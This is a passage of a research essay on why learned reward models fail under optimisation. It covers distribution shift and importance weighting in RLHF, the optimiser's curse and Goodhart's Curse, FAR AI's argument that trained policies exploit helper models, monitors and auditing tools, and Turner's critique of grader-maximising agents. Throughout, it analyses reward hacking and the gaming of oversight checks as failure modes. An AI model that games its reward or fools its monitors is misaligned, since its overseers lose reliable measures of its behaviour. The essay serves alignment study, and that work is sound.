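A reward model fitted at the start has a slope of 2, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers. By $\mu = 2$ it has lost everything it gained. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the starting policy would only make the estimate of the slope more precise. A line fitted at $\mu = 1$ would be flat, so training would not lengthen the answers further.

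Ackermann and colleagues give the general version. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's comparisons, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's. By definition, $\theta^\circ$ can do no better than $\theta^*$ on the current policy's comparisons, and after the first training step it typically does worse. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy brings the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$ rather than $\theta^*$. This error affects the direction of the policy updates, so even unlimited data and training may not produce the best policy.

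### Making old comparisons count differently

The obvious fix is to collect new comparisons from the current policy, but that costs time and money. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting instead. They keep the old comparisons and make some count for more, in proportion to how much likelier each pair of answers has become:

$$w(x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

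The weight for each comparison is the product of the density ratios of its two answers. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so computing the weight requires no new samples or labels. On average, the weighted loss on the old policy's comparisons equals the unweighted loss on the new policy's. In the length example, weighting the old data for a policy at $\mu = 1$ gives long answers more influence, and with enough data the fitted line is flat, as it should be.

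Weighting makes the fit less precise. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for the weighted fit that shrinks as data accumulate but grows in proportion to the largest weight.

Refitting the reward model after every update would take too much compute, so they work in rounds. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model with new weights, and continue training. At each refit they also move the anchor of the KL penalty, so the penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the starting policy. They expect the refitted reward model to be most accurate there.

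They first tried this on a toy problem in which the policy picks a point in a square. The true reward has many bumps, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to learn them. Standard training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while three rounds with exact weights came close to the optimum. This demonstrates the principle clearly, but under favourable conditions. The starting policy covers the whole square, with a density at the corners about 4% of that at the centre, so the old data include examples from everywhere the policy could go.

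### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

The main experiments used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving short chatbot answers. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of answers for each starting policy. It also judged the trained policies by how often their answers beat reference answers. The policies came from Pythia and Qwen, two families of open language models.

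| Task and policy | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Every other row is a single run. For summaries, the two-round version used 200,000 samples and standard training used 300,000, so longer training can't explain its advantage. The gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, with the win rate on summaries going from 57.0% to 62.9% and 70.4%. On the chatbot task, the improvement was only two to four points.

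The whole procedure therefore beats standard training in every comparison, but reweighting is only one of several changes it makes.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Ackermann and colleagues took the method apart on the summarisation task with Pythia 1B, using one seed:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% |
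| Old reward model, KL anchor moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

(The value network predicts the score that the policy can expect, and training uses it to decide which outputs did better than expected.)

The full method gained 12.1 points over three rounds, compared with 7.9 from moving the anchor while keeping the old reward model. Its lead was 1.1 points after two rounds and 4.2 after three. Results varied by two or three points between seeds in the main experiment, so the first difference means very little. The second may be real, particularly as runs that share a starting model and dataset probably vary less, but one run isn't enough to be sure.

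The anchor result is hard to reconcile with the shift view. Moving the anchor lets the policy go further from the outputs the reward model was trained on, and nobody updated the reward model to compensate. If its outdated fit had been the main obstacle, quality should have fallen, but it rose by almost eight points. The old reward model's scores were apparently still useful well beyond where the usual penalty had kept the policy. Ackermann and colleagues did check whether the penalty in standard training was simply too strong. Weakening it helped, but not enough to match the full method. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting the reward model either, because the full method also moves the anchor.

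Exact weights would have been very uneven, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in the language experiments. They replaced the density ratio with a version that can't exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely, and which the current policy would never produce in practice, still gets a weight of about 0.9, so it counts for almost as much as a comparison that matters enormously in theory.

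They also tried larger powers, without the cap. A power of 0.03 would cut the weight of that irrelevant pair to 0.05, a large change. The win rates were 74.3% for a power of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, against 64.4% for standard training in the same set of runs. If the weights explained the gain over standard training, one would expect stronger weights to make some consistent difference, but there is no trend.

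The missing experiment is a refit with all weights equal. Without it, we can't rule out that the gain comes simply from having a second reward model. Two networks trained on the same comparisons can differ in their accidental errors, so an output that exploits the first won't necessarily score well with the second. This is a guess, but it fits the reported numbers at least as well as the reweighting explanation does.

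Research on other deep networks also gives reason for doubt. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 and found that the weights mattered early in training, but that for most ratios the effect vanished after enough passes through the data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a replication with broadly the same outcome. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, offer a theory for the case where a network can classify all its training examples correctly. Roughly, such a network does not have to compromise between examples, so the weights have little effect on the result.

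A reward model may stop training before it reaches that stage, so weighting the training points could still matter. But the finding also bears on the premise that the model is misspecified. A large network may be flexible enough to fit every training point, unlike a straight line fitted to a curve, with arbitrary predictions between the points. Its errors on new outputs would then come from a lack of data there, and reweighting the existing points wouldn't correct them.

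Ackermann and colleagues give a sound argument that distribution shift can make a reward model unreliable. Their procedure helps, but their experiments don't show that it does so by correcting the shift.

### The old data have to cover the new outputs

Flattening the weights was probably unavoidable. A weighted dataset of $N$ pairs is equivalent to roughly $N / \mathbb{E}[w^2]$ equally weighted ones, and for pairs of answers $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is at least $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point. In the length example, 278,496 pairs are equivalent to about 37,700 at $\mu = 1$, 93 at $\mu = 2$ and less than one at $\mu = 3$. For any policy, this many pairs are equivalent to less than one once the divergence passes 6.3 nats, and Ackermann and colleagues plot their results on a scale that extends to 80 nats. At such distances, exact weights would put nearly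 all the weight on a handful of pairs, and weights flat enough to avoid this barely correct for the shift.

Importance weighting also formally requires that the starting policy be able to produce everything the new policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always meet this requirement, since they give every possible text some probability. This helps little in practice, because a kind of answer that the starting policy gives once in ten million attempts probably appears nowhere among 557,000 labelled answers, and weighting can't supply comparisons that are missing from the data.

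What matters in practice is coverage. Researchers on offline reinforcement learning, where a system has to learn from a fixed record, usually measure it by the largest density ratio between the policy they hope to learn and the one that produced the record:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a company that can't collect better data by testing an unsafe driving system on the road, so it must rely on logs of human driving. If the logs contain nothing resembling the manoeuvres of the best policy, $C$ is infinite and improvement is impossible without further assumptions. When $C$ is finite, a number of samples proportional to $C$ suffices, according to a result that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes from Rashidinejad and colleagues. For preference data, *Can RLHF be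 More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) cites a theorem that one can compute a policy that competes with any policy the dataset covers well, but this guarantee does not extend to policies the dataset covers badly.

A KL penalty is one way to keep the policy inside the covered region. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare reinforcement learning that uses this penalty with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference comparisons and needs no separate reward model. They prove that DPO needs data that cover every possible policy, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs coverage only of policies within some KL distance of the starting one. It needs less coverage because it samples from the current policy and can measure how far that policy has moved.

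Even this weaker condition can fail badly, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because density ratios can be enormous when the KL divergence is small. Such ratios also make the penalty ineffective when errors are heavy-tailed.

These theorems limit what anyone can guarantee "without further assumptions". They do not imply that a reward model must be wrong outside the covered region, and neural networks often generalise to inputs unlike their training data. The success of the moved anchor suggests that this reward model did so to some extent.

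Part of the shift is also predictable, since the KL-penalised policy reweights each output by an exponential function of its score. Developers could therefore give high-scoring outputs more weight when they first fit the reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea in a simplified setting where quality depends on one hidden direction in the input. It recommends mild weights while the network is still learning that direction, because strong weights would concentrate training on a few misleading high scores.

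The weights can be stronger afterwards, but the guarantees depend on where the weights come from. The guarantees are fairly good if the source is noisy measurements of true quality. In practice the source would be a preliminary reward model, whose errors enter the bound and narrow the range of penalties for which the bound is useful. If that model overrates the wrong outputs, it will direct the effort to them.

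### Being right where the policy is now

The coverage problem is much smaller if the developer keeps collecting new data. In the length example, a single jump from $\mu = 0$ to $\mu = 3$ divides the value of the old pairs by about 66 million. If the developer moves in six steps of 0.5 and collects new comparisons before each step, every batch keeps about 61% of its value for the next step.

Huang, Xia and colleagues try to get a similar benefit without new labels. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with its text, and they update part of the model at every training step. They report gains of 5.2 to 8.0 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. But the comparisons for these updates come from the reward model itself, which scores a group of answers and treats the highest-scoring one as better than the lowest. If a flaw earns an answer the highest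 score, the update treats that answer as the better one. The activations may carry useful information that the text lacks, but the updates contain no new human judgements about the kinds of answers the policy now produces.

The argument is stronger with real labels. One version of it came up in response to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research organisation FAR AI. The post warned that if a helper AI gives feedback to a main AI and is vulnerable to adversarial attack, the main AI can earn a better rating by exploiting the helper than by doing the task.

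A critic replied that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback tolerates a fragile reward model well. If the policy finds a weakness in the reward model, the outputs that exploit it show up among those that people compare, people mark them down, and the next reward model no longer has that weakness. It will have others, but it only has to capture people's preferences about the current policy's outputs well enough for a little more optimisation before the next batch of labels. The developers deploy the policy and can throw the reward model away. On this argument, fragility means that developers need more labels, and the critic thought that larger models were already learning from fewer.

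A defender of the post accepted much of this but disagreed, largely about the number of labels needed. The defender thought that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. If people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the number of labels might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, whereas it would grow only linearly with a reward model that generalised properly. The defender expected the shortage of labels to be worst when developers want a system to do something better than any human example in its training data, since that takes far more optimisation than bringing out an ability it already has. The defender also thought that current reward models were not even locally reliable.

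Both sides agreed that the human judges must not be fooled. The critic considered this a separate problem, but the defender pointed out that the correction stops working once outputs become too complicated for people to assess.

What counts as "near the current policy" is also unclear, because a small move in KL divergence can make an overrated output common even if it was too rare to appear in the last batch of comparisons. New labels then correct the error only after the policy has begun to exploit it. In training a chatbot, this wastes some effort. The delay would be more serious if a single bad output could do great damage, which the critic explicitly assumed could not happen.

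## The view that the problem is adversarial exploitation

An optimiser favours outputs that a learned objective scores too highly, which are the same outputs an attacker would choose deliberately. People who hold this view think it matters little that the optimiser has no intent to attack. They expect a learned objective under optimisation to fail in much the same way as other models fail under attack.

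### The best of several noisy estimates

The idea began with auctions. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bids an honest estimate of its value, with a random error of around $2, as likely to be too high as too low. The winner is probably someone who guessed too high, which economists call the winner's curse. With ten bidders and a standard deviation of $2, the winning bid averages about $13.

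*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a single decision-maker choosing among options has the same problem. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through Smith and Winkler's simplest case: three options all have a true value of exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

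The proof takes one line. In the notation used earlier, $\hat y$ is the option with the highest estimate $r$, and $y^*$ is the one with the highest true value $r^*$:

$$r(\hat y) - r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; r(\hat y) - r^*(y^*) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - r^*(y^*)$$

The left side is the disappointment. The right side is the error in the estimate for an option selected without using the analyst's estimates. If the estimates are unbiased, this error averages zero, so the average disappointment can't be less than zero.

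Disappointment is not the same as a bad choice. When all the options are equally good, the analyst loses nothing by picking the wrong one. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. They had underestimated the disappointment in these cases, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
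|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Errors that the options share do less harm. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

Selection does more damage when some estimates are noisier than others. In another of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the highest is for one of the −$20 actions about 90% of the time.

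Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are and gives noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the analyst expects actions to be worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15, and knows how noisy each estimate is. A bad action that looks worth $96 then gets a revised value of about −$3, while a good one that looks worth $12 keeps nearly all of that value. But if the analyst wrongly believes that every estimate has a standard deviation of $2, the bad action's revised value is still $94. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. Arbital's objection is that a search over enough options will find any errors in the prior or the noise estimates.

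### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose an AI system learns a measure U that is meant to match people's true values V. Even if U is unbiased in any given region, a system that searches for high U will tend to find places where U exceeds V. Arbital compares this to a genie that seems to hunt for loopholes in a wish. The system does not intend harm, but very high values of U are unusually likely to be errors. A more powerful system searches more possibilities, so it can find smaller loopholes.

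One response is to have the system treat U as an uncertain estimate and avoid actions whose value it is unsure about. Arbital argues that the search will then favour actions about which the system is wrongly confident. The protection may also weaken as the system learns. Suppose its designers have mistakenly defined human values as whatever brains most strongly want. While the system knows little about brains, it has reason to take people's objections as evidence about what they want. Once it has learned everything about brains, it might conclude that people should get heroin, and it would have nothing left to learn from their objections.

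Arbital concedes that nobody had convincingly written down the conditions under which the curse applies. If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. Maximising human happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, but maximising smiles might produce tiny molecular smiley faces and no happiness. Arbital's tentative explanation for this asymmetry is that the best outcome is one of many local peaks of U, and the highest peak is somewhere else. Gans's three outputs fit this description, since C narrowly outscores A. Later results on heavy-tailed errors, and on errors that vary with quality, supply some of the missing conditions.

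A comment under the article proposed another answer. People's values depend on high-level features of the world, such as whether someone is happy, and a neural network would have to estimate those features from many low-level details. A system that can adjust the details can raise the estimate without changing the feature itself. The commenter considers this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". The problem requires an input with many dimensions, which would explain why the case with two normally distributed variables is harmless.

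The commenter also noted that choosing the best of n data points is a crude search over inputs, using selection instead of gradients. More speculatively, the commenter suggested that an agent pursuing a friend's values instead of one's own would probably go less badly wrong, because friends recognise much the same features even though they weigh things differently. If so, the main task is to learn the features that people use.

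### FAR AI's argument about helpers

FAR AI's 2023 post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* is the most developed version of the view. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other models, such as reward models, to train or check it. FAR AI calls these models helpers and argues that they are exploitable by default. At the time, it knew of no machine-learning system doing anything non-trivial that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

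Image classifiers were the best-studied case. The post cites DensePure, then a leading defence, which mathematically guaranteed 77.8% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection against very small changes to an image. Against changes three times as large, still invisible to people, it guaranteed 54.6%. The best ordinary classifiers got 91.0% on unaltered photos. Even superhuman Go programs had lost to opponents built to beat them, and the post gives this as a reason to doubt that skill makes a system robust.

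Whether the main system exploits a helper depends on its ability and its incentive to do so. The post rates several approaches on both, and calls the ratings subjective:

| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge | Medium | High | High |
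| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning on a reward model ranks high because the policy is trained to get a better score by whatever means work. The policy need not be clever, or even aware that the reward model exists. The post points out that many algorithms for finding adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they defeat, so the "adversary" might just be gradient descent.

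Imitation applies much less pressure of this kind because the model is trained to match examples, but it limits performance to around human level. In the amplified version, a model answers hard questions by asking copies of itself easier ones. It probably has good information about its own weaknesses, but it has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. Auditing tools give no training signal, so the incentive to fool them is indirect. That incentive grows if developers respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and repeating the audit, because each attempt is another chance to pass by fooling the tool.

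Given these ratings, the post would predict more trouble from a policy trained to raise the helper's score than from one that moved equally far from familiar outputs without that training. The distribution-shift view doesn't obviously predict this difference.

### The 2023 forecast and what has happened since

In March 2023 the post gave odds on when adversarial robustness would be solved, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did:

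| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solved" was a deliberately low bar, meaning that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem could still count as solved if a trick reliably won an attacker 10% more in a trade.

Hope for an early solution rested on a new insight or steady progress, though a decade of research had achieved little. A later solution seemed more likely because by then a great deal of money would depend on vulnerable systems, and AI could do some of the research. The post compares this to cryptography, where codebreakers won for decades until ciphers such as AES, adopted in 2001, withstood their attacks. The reason to expect no solution at all was that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders.

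Later evidence points both ways. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how a one-character change to the attack code defeated a defence published at a top security conference. The defence's accuracy dropped from about 92% on clean images to 5% under attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues at FAR AI and elsewhere (2025) found that attacks improved faster with extra computing power than defences did for every language model they studied. But they thought larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

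Adam Gleave, FAR AI's co-founder, had expected for most of a decade that attackers would keep winning. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said he had partly changed his mind. Defenders who use the right methods now seem to have the advantage in preventing language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. Getting such help is harder than flipping one decision by an image classifier, because the model has to understand a harmful plan and assist with it for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it.

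That is encouraging for preventing misuse, but it applies poorly to reward models. A reward model takes an answer and returns one number, and a policy gains whenever that number is too high. This is much closer to the image classifier than to the long conversation. Developers could add other monitors to check the answers, but if training also rewards the policy for passing those checks, the monitors become part of what the policy is optimising.

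The gap between average-case and worst-case performance may not be closing on its own. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR AI's report on a meeting of researchers, one speaker's benchmarks showed accuracy rising steadily over recent generations of models while reliability stayed nearly flat. Rewording a request could still make the models fail. The benchmarks tested AI agents under ordinary variation, so they don't directly measure how a reward model performs under optimisation.

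### From image classifiers to reward models

None of this implies that a reward model will fail in training. People who attack classifiers can often use the model's gradients to work out how to change every part of the input at once. A policy in training usually receives only scores, and it starts from natural text.

Suppose a scorer mistakenly responds to 10,000 irrelevant features of an answer. In ordinary answers, each feature is independently as likely to be present as absent, and the score shifts by 0.01 in one direction if it is present and the other if it is absent. These errors mostly cancel, so the total error has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who knows the gradient can set all 10,000 features to raise the score and gain 100 points, while picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 ordinary answers gains about 3.2.

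Reinforcement learning falls in between, because a policy can learn to favour many features slightly. Gaining 10 points on average requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats, and gaining all 100 requires about 6,900. At 80 nats, the top of the scale on which Ackermann and colleagues plot their results, the policy could gain at most about 12.6 points. The attacker's 100 points are therefore a large overestimate of the danger from training. But half a million ordinary answers would probably include no error above 5 points, so testing on such answers would miss errors that the policy can reach.

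The irrelevant features in this example waste effort but don't lower quality. True quality falls only if the features that raise the score also make answers worse or displace something that would make them better.

Attackers also differ from optimisers in what they hold fixed. Someone who alters a photo of a bird to fool a classifier makes sure that it still looks like a bird, so any change in the classification is an error. A policy, however, can raise its score by writing better answers, and early in training that may be the easiest way. The existence of adversarial examples doesn't show when exploiting errors becomes easier than improving. That depends on the reward model and on how many real improvements the policy can still make.

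In other respects training is harder to defend against. Most research on classifiers limits the attacker to tiny changes, while a policy may rewrite the whole answer. FAR AI's post describes unrestricted attacks as more realistic and much harder to stop. It adds that people have often fooled models without access to their gradients, and that reward models give high scores to gibberish even after several rounds of new labels. However, when Kwa and colleagues searched an open reward model, they found high-scoring strings of tokens that a policy could hardly have benefited from.

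Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that resist attack. That seems reasonable for a typical application, because few people have a motive to fool a model that sorts holiday photos. A learned objective used in training is different, because the optimiser is always searching for inputs that the objective rates highly.

These errors vary in how much harm they do. FAR AI's post gives the hypothetical example of a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for endlessly circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. The flaw would be infuriating but not deadly. A developer who only needs to rule out catastrophes can therefore tolerate many exploitable errors, as long as the reward model never gives a catastrophe a high score.

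### A deep fault or a repairable one

Ackermann and colleagues' second reward model may have helped because its accidental errors differed from the first one's. If a reward model's errors come from the data instead, a replacement may have the same ones. Adversarial examples offer some evidence that errors can come from the data. An image made to fool one classifier often fools others into the same wrong answer, which would be unlikely if the errors were accidental.

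In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on altered images with the wrong labels, such as a photo of a bird labelled "bicycle" and altered so that a classifier would identify it as one. The new classifier still did well on ordinary photos. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people don't notice but that do help to tell bicycles from birds. On this account, the network learned real patterns in its data, but the data weren't enough to specify what people wanted it to learn.

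*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) suggests that training can also go wrong in a simpler way. A network was trained on a million points to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding one of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million new points, but its boundary was wrong along most axes, so a deliberate search could find points that it misclassified. Those points are rare, but they lie on the same spheres as the training data and so are not out of distribution in the usual sense. This makes it hard to treat every such failure as distribution shift.

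The essay's hopeful evidence came from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who worked with classifiers whose training had included altered images. New alterations designed to fool these classifiers also changed what people saw. The alterations were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photos, and random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers' remaining weaknesses were apparently similar to those of human vision. The essay tentatively concluded that the fault could be repaired, though this might take much more computation.

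Several participants thought images were too easy a case. Developers can assume that a slightly altered photo of a bird still shows a bird, so they can reuse its label. Nobody has a similar rule for plans or possible futures, where a small change can alter the correct label. Asking people to label each one would be slow, and people can be fooled too. Another participant doubted that categories such as "profitable business plan" have smooth boundaries. An irregular boundary doesn't cause problems for typical plans, but it matters when a search selects which plans to propose.

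Others disputed whether the unusual outputs lie outside the training distribution, using a version of the coverage problem as their example. If random button-pressing gets past the first boss of a video game once in $10^{100}$ attempts, a winning run is formally part of the distribution, but a training set of a million attempts will almost certainly not contain one. When the model is then asked for high-scoring runs, the result depends entirely on how well it extrapolates from the attempts it was trained on.

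Even if a scorer could recognise every unfamiliar output, marking them all down would block good solutions as well as exploits. Developers want AI systems to find solutions that nobody has thought of, and during the search an ingenious solution and an exploit both appear as unusual outputs with very high scores.

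## The view that the problem comes from maximising a learned score at all

Better data, fresh labels and training against attacks all aim to produce a scorer that stays reliable when an AI system searches for the plan with the highest score. In a series of essays from 2022, one of them written with Garrett Baker, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that developers should give up this kind of search instead. A system that searches for the highest score is also searching for the scorer's mistakes, and Turner thought no scorer would stay reliable under that search.

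### An agent that looks for its grader's mistakes

Turner starts from a common design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose developers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train the actor to care only about getting the highest score. If the training works perfectly, the actor cares about scores and not about diamonds. It can get a high score by proposing a plan that would produce many diamonds or one that confuses the grader.

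Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would rate as hard work. At first both versions of the boy behave well. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly inflates her rating of any plan that takes her son near the gym, so the boy who cares about her ratings starts to spend time there. If he becomes clever enough, he might discover that some pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million, when good plans usually get 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a pattern.

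Turner expects even graders that sound excellent to give their highest scores to bad plans, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If wise people spent 5,000 years assessing each plan, some long sequence of actions would impair their judgement and get them to write down a huge number. If the grader instead counted the diamonds in existence a hundred years from now, the easiest way to score well might be to make a great many that last only for that day. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

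Simple goals don't seem to help. Turner expects a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, just as it would exploit one for human values. To Turner, this suggests that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of what people want. Turner grants that a grader has no errors to exploit if it gives 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else, but to build it, the developers must already know the plan they want.

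In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

### Values that steer the search

Turner argues that maximising a learned score is unnecessary because people manage without it. A person who likes candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. If one of these habits disappeared, the person would still like candy. The habits influence decisions in the situations where they arise, but nothing in the person's mind searches for whatever would trigger them most strongly, so they don't have to give sensible results for every imaginable plan.

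People also choose what to think about. An agent that wants diamonds, and can predict where a line of thought will lead, has a reason to avoid thoughts that would trick it, since being wrong about diamonds means getting fewer of them. Mistakes still happen, as in Turner's example of someone choosing among three research projects who passes over the best one because of a bad mood. This is a mild form of the optimiser's curse, which nobody expects to be fatal.

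Turner also sketched such an agent in code, while warning that the sketch leaves a lot out. The agent starts with an empty plan, samples five possible changes, adopts the first that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. This is still a search that raises a score. Each round can make a particular change up to five times as likely as it would be under the plan generator alone, so over ten rounds a particular sequence of changes can become nearly ten million times as likely. If the agent is safe, its safety comes from what its generator proposes and how well it recognises dangerous lines of thought.

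One critic accepted that an agent with the right values would be safe, but asked how developers would get the values right. If they accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to want pictures, and it will pursue them as competently as it would have pursued diamonds. Turner replied that imperfect values are much less dangerous than imperfect graders. Two people obsessed with diamonds might prefer different colours, but superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, whereas an AI system that cares about evaluations of diamonds would not.

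The critic didn't think the two kinds of error were so different. A grader only needs to be robust enough that its particular actor can't exploit it. An agent that sincerely wants diamonds may also discover a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and then it has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. If it has an enormous number of factories, even a 0.001% saving gives it a reason to investigate. Its search for efficiency therefore leads it to borderline cases of its concept of a diamond, although it never set out to fool itself.

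Turner's distinction seems sound when applied to what a trained agent aims at, because a system that isn't looking for errors should find fewer of them. But Turner explicitly exempts using a grader to reward an agent during training, which is how most reward models are used. A different kind of agent would remove the search for errors during planning, but not the selection for overrated outputs during training.

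### Must a safe system withstand attack?

In early 2023, a participant in an online forum asked why the safety properties of powerful AI systems should have to hold under attack. The participant accepted that some of a public chatbot's millions of users try to break it, but couldn't see who would attack a system from the inside. If the system itself is trying to break its safety properties, the participant argued, its designers have already made a massive mistake.

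The most direct answer was that the planner is the attacker. An agent might have three networks: one suggests actions, another predicts their outcomes, and a third estimates the value of those outcomes. A tree search uses all three to choose the action with the highest estimated value. If the third network overrates some strange outcome, a good search will find it. Another participant compared this to a game master whose home-made rules accidentally let players combine bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion into a bomb that kills the final boss. The players mean the game master no harm, but they are trying to win and they read the rules closely.

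A defender of Turner's position objected that this misdescribes how a sensible agent uses its planner. People ask how to get to a bar or win a promotion, not what would produce the highest rating from their own sense of value, and they reject plans that seem too extreme.

The two sides debated this using an imaginary material called Liemonds, which is far cheaper to make than diamonds but which the agent's value function can't tell apart from them. The first side expected a clever agent to think of Liemonds eventually, as it would any other profitable idea. They compared this to a person who cares about saving lives and decides that uploading minds to a computer counts, which is a very odd result given what evolution selected for. The defender answered that making Liemonds takes different research from making diamonds, and that nothing in the agent's training would have led it to do that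 research.

Both sides agreed that the value function has to be robust if an agent gives every possible future a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This is the formula for the KL-penalised policy with the starting policy left out. The defender thought that no competent agent would plan this way, while the other side thought that practical agents approximate this kind of planning and get closer to it as they improve. By then they were arguing mostly about how wide a search capable systems carry out, rather than about what robustness means.

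The defender also offered to bet that if you draw 10,000 images from a face generator and keep the five that a classifier scores highest, those five will still be pictures of faces. The other side expected the same result but pointed out that this is very little selection. Choosing one output from 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection, where each bit halves the share of outputs that survive, so the method is safe only if reaching an exploit takes more than 13 bits. A developer could accept that condition and deliberately limit the selection.

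### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this into a formal method called quantilisation. It needs a trusted distribution $\pi_0$ over outputs or actions, a score, and a fraction $q$. A quantiliser ranks everything in the distribution by score, discards all but the top fraction $q$, and picks at random from what remains, keeping the original proportions:

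$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

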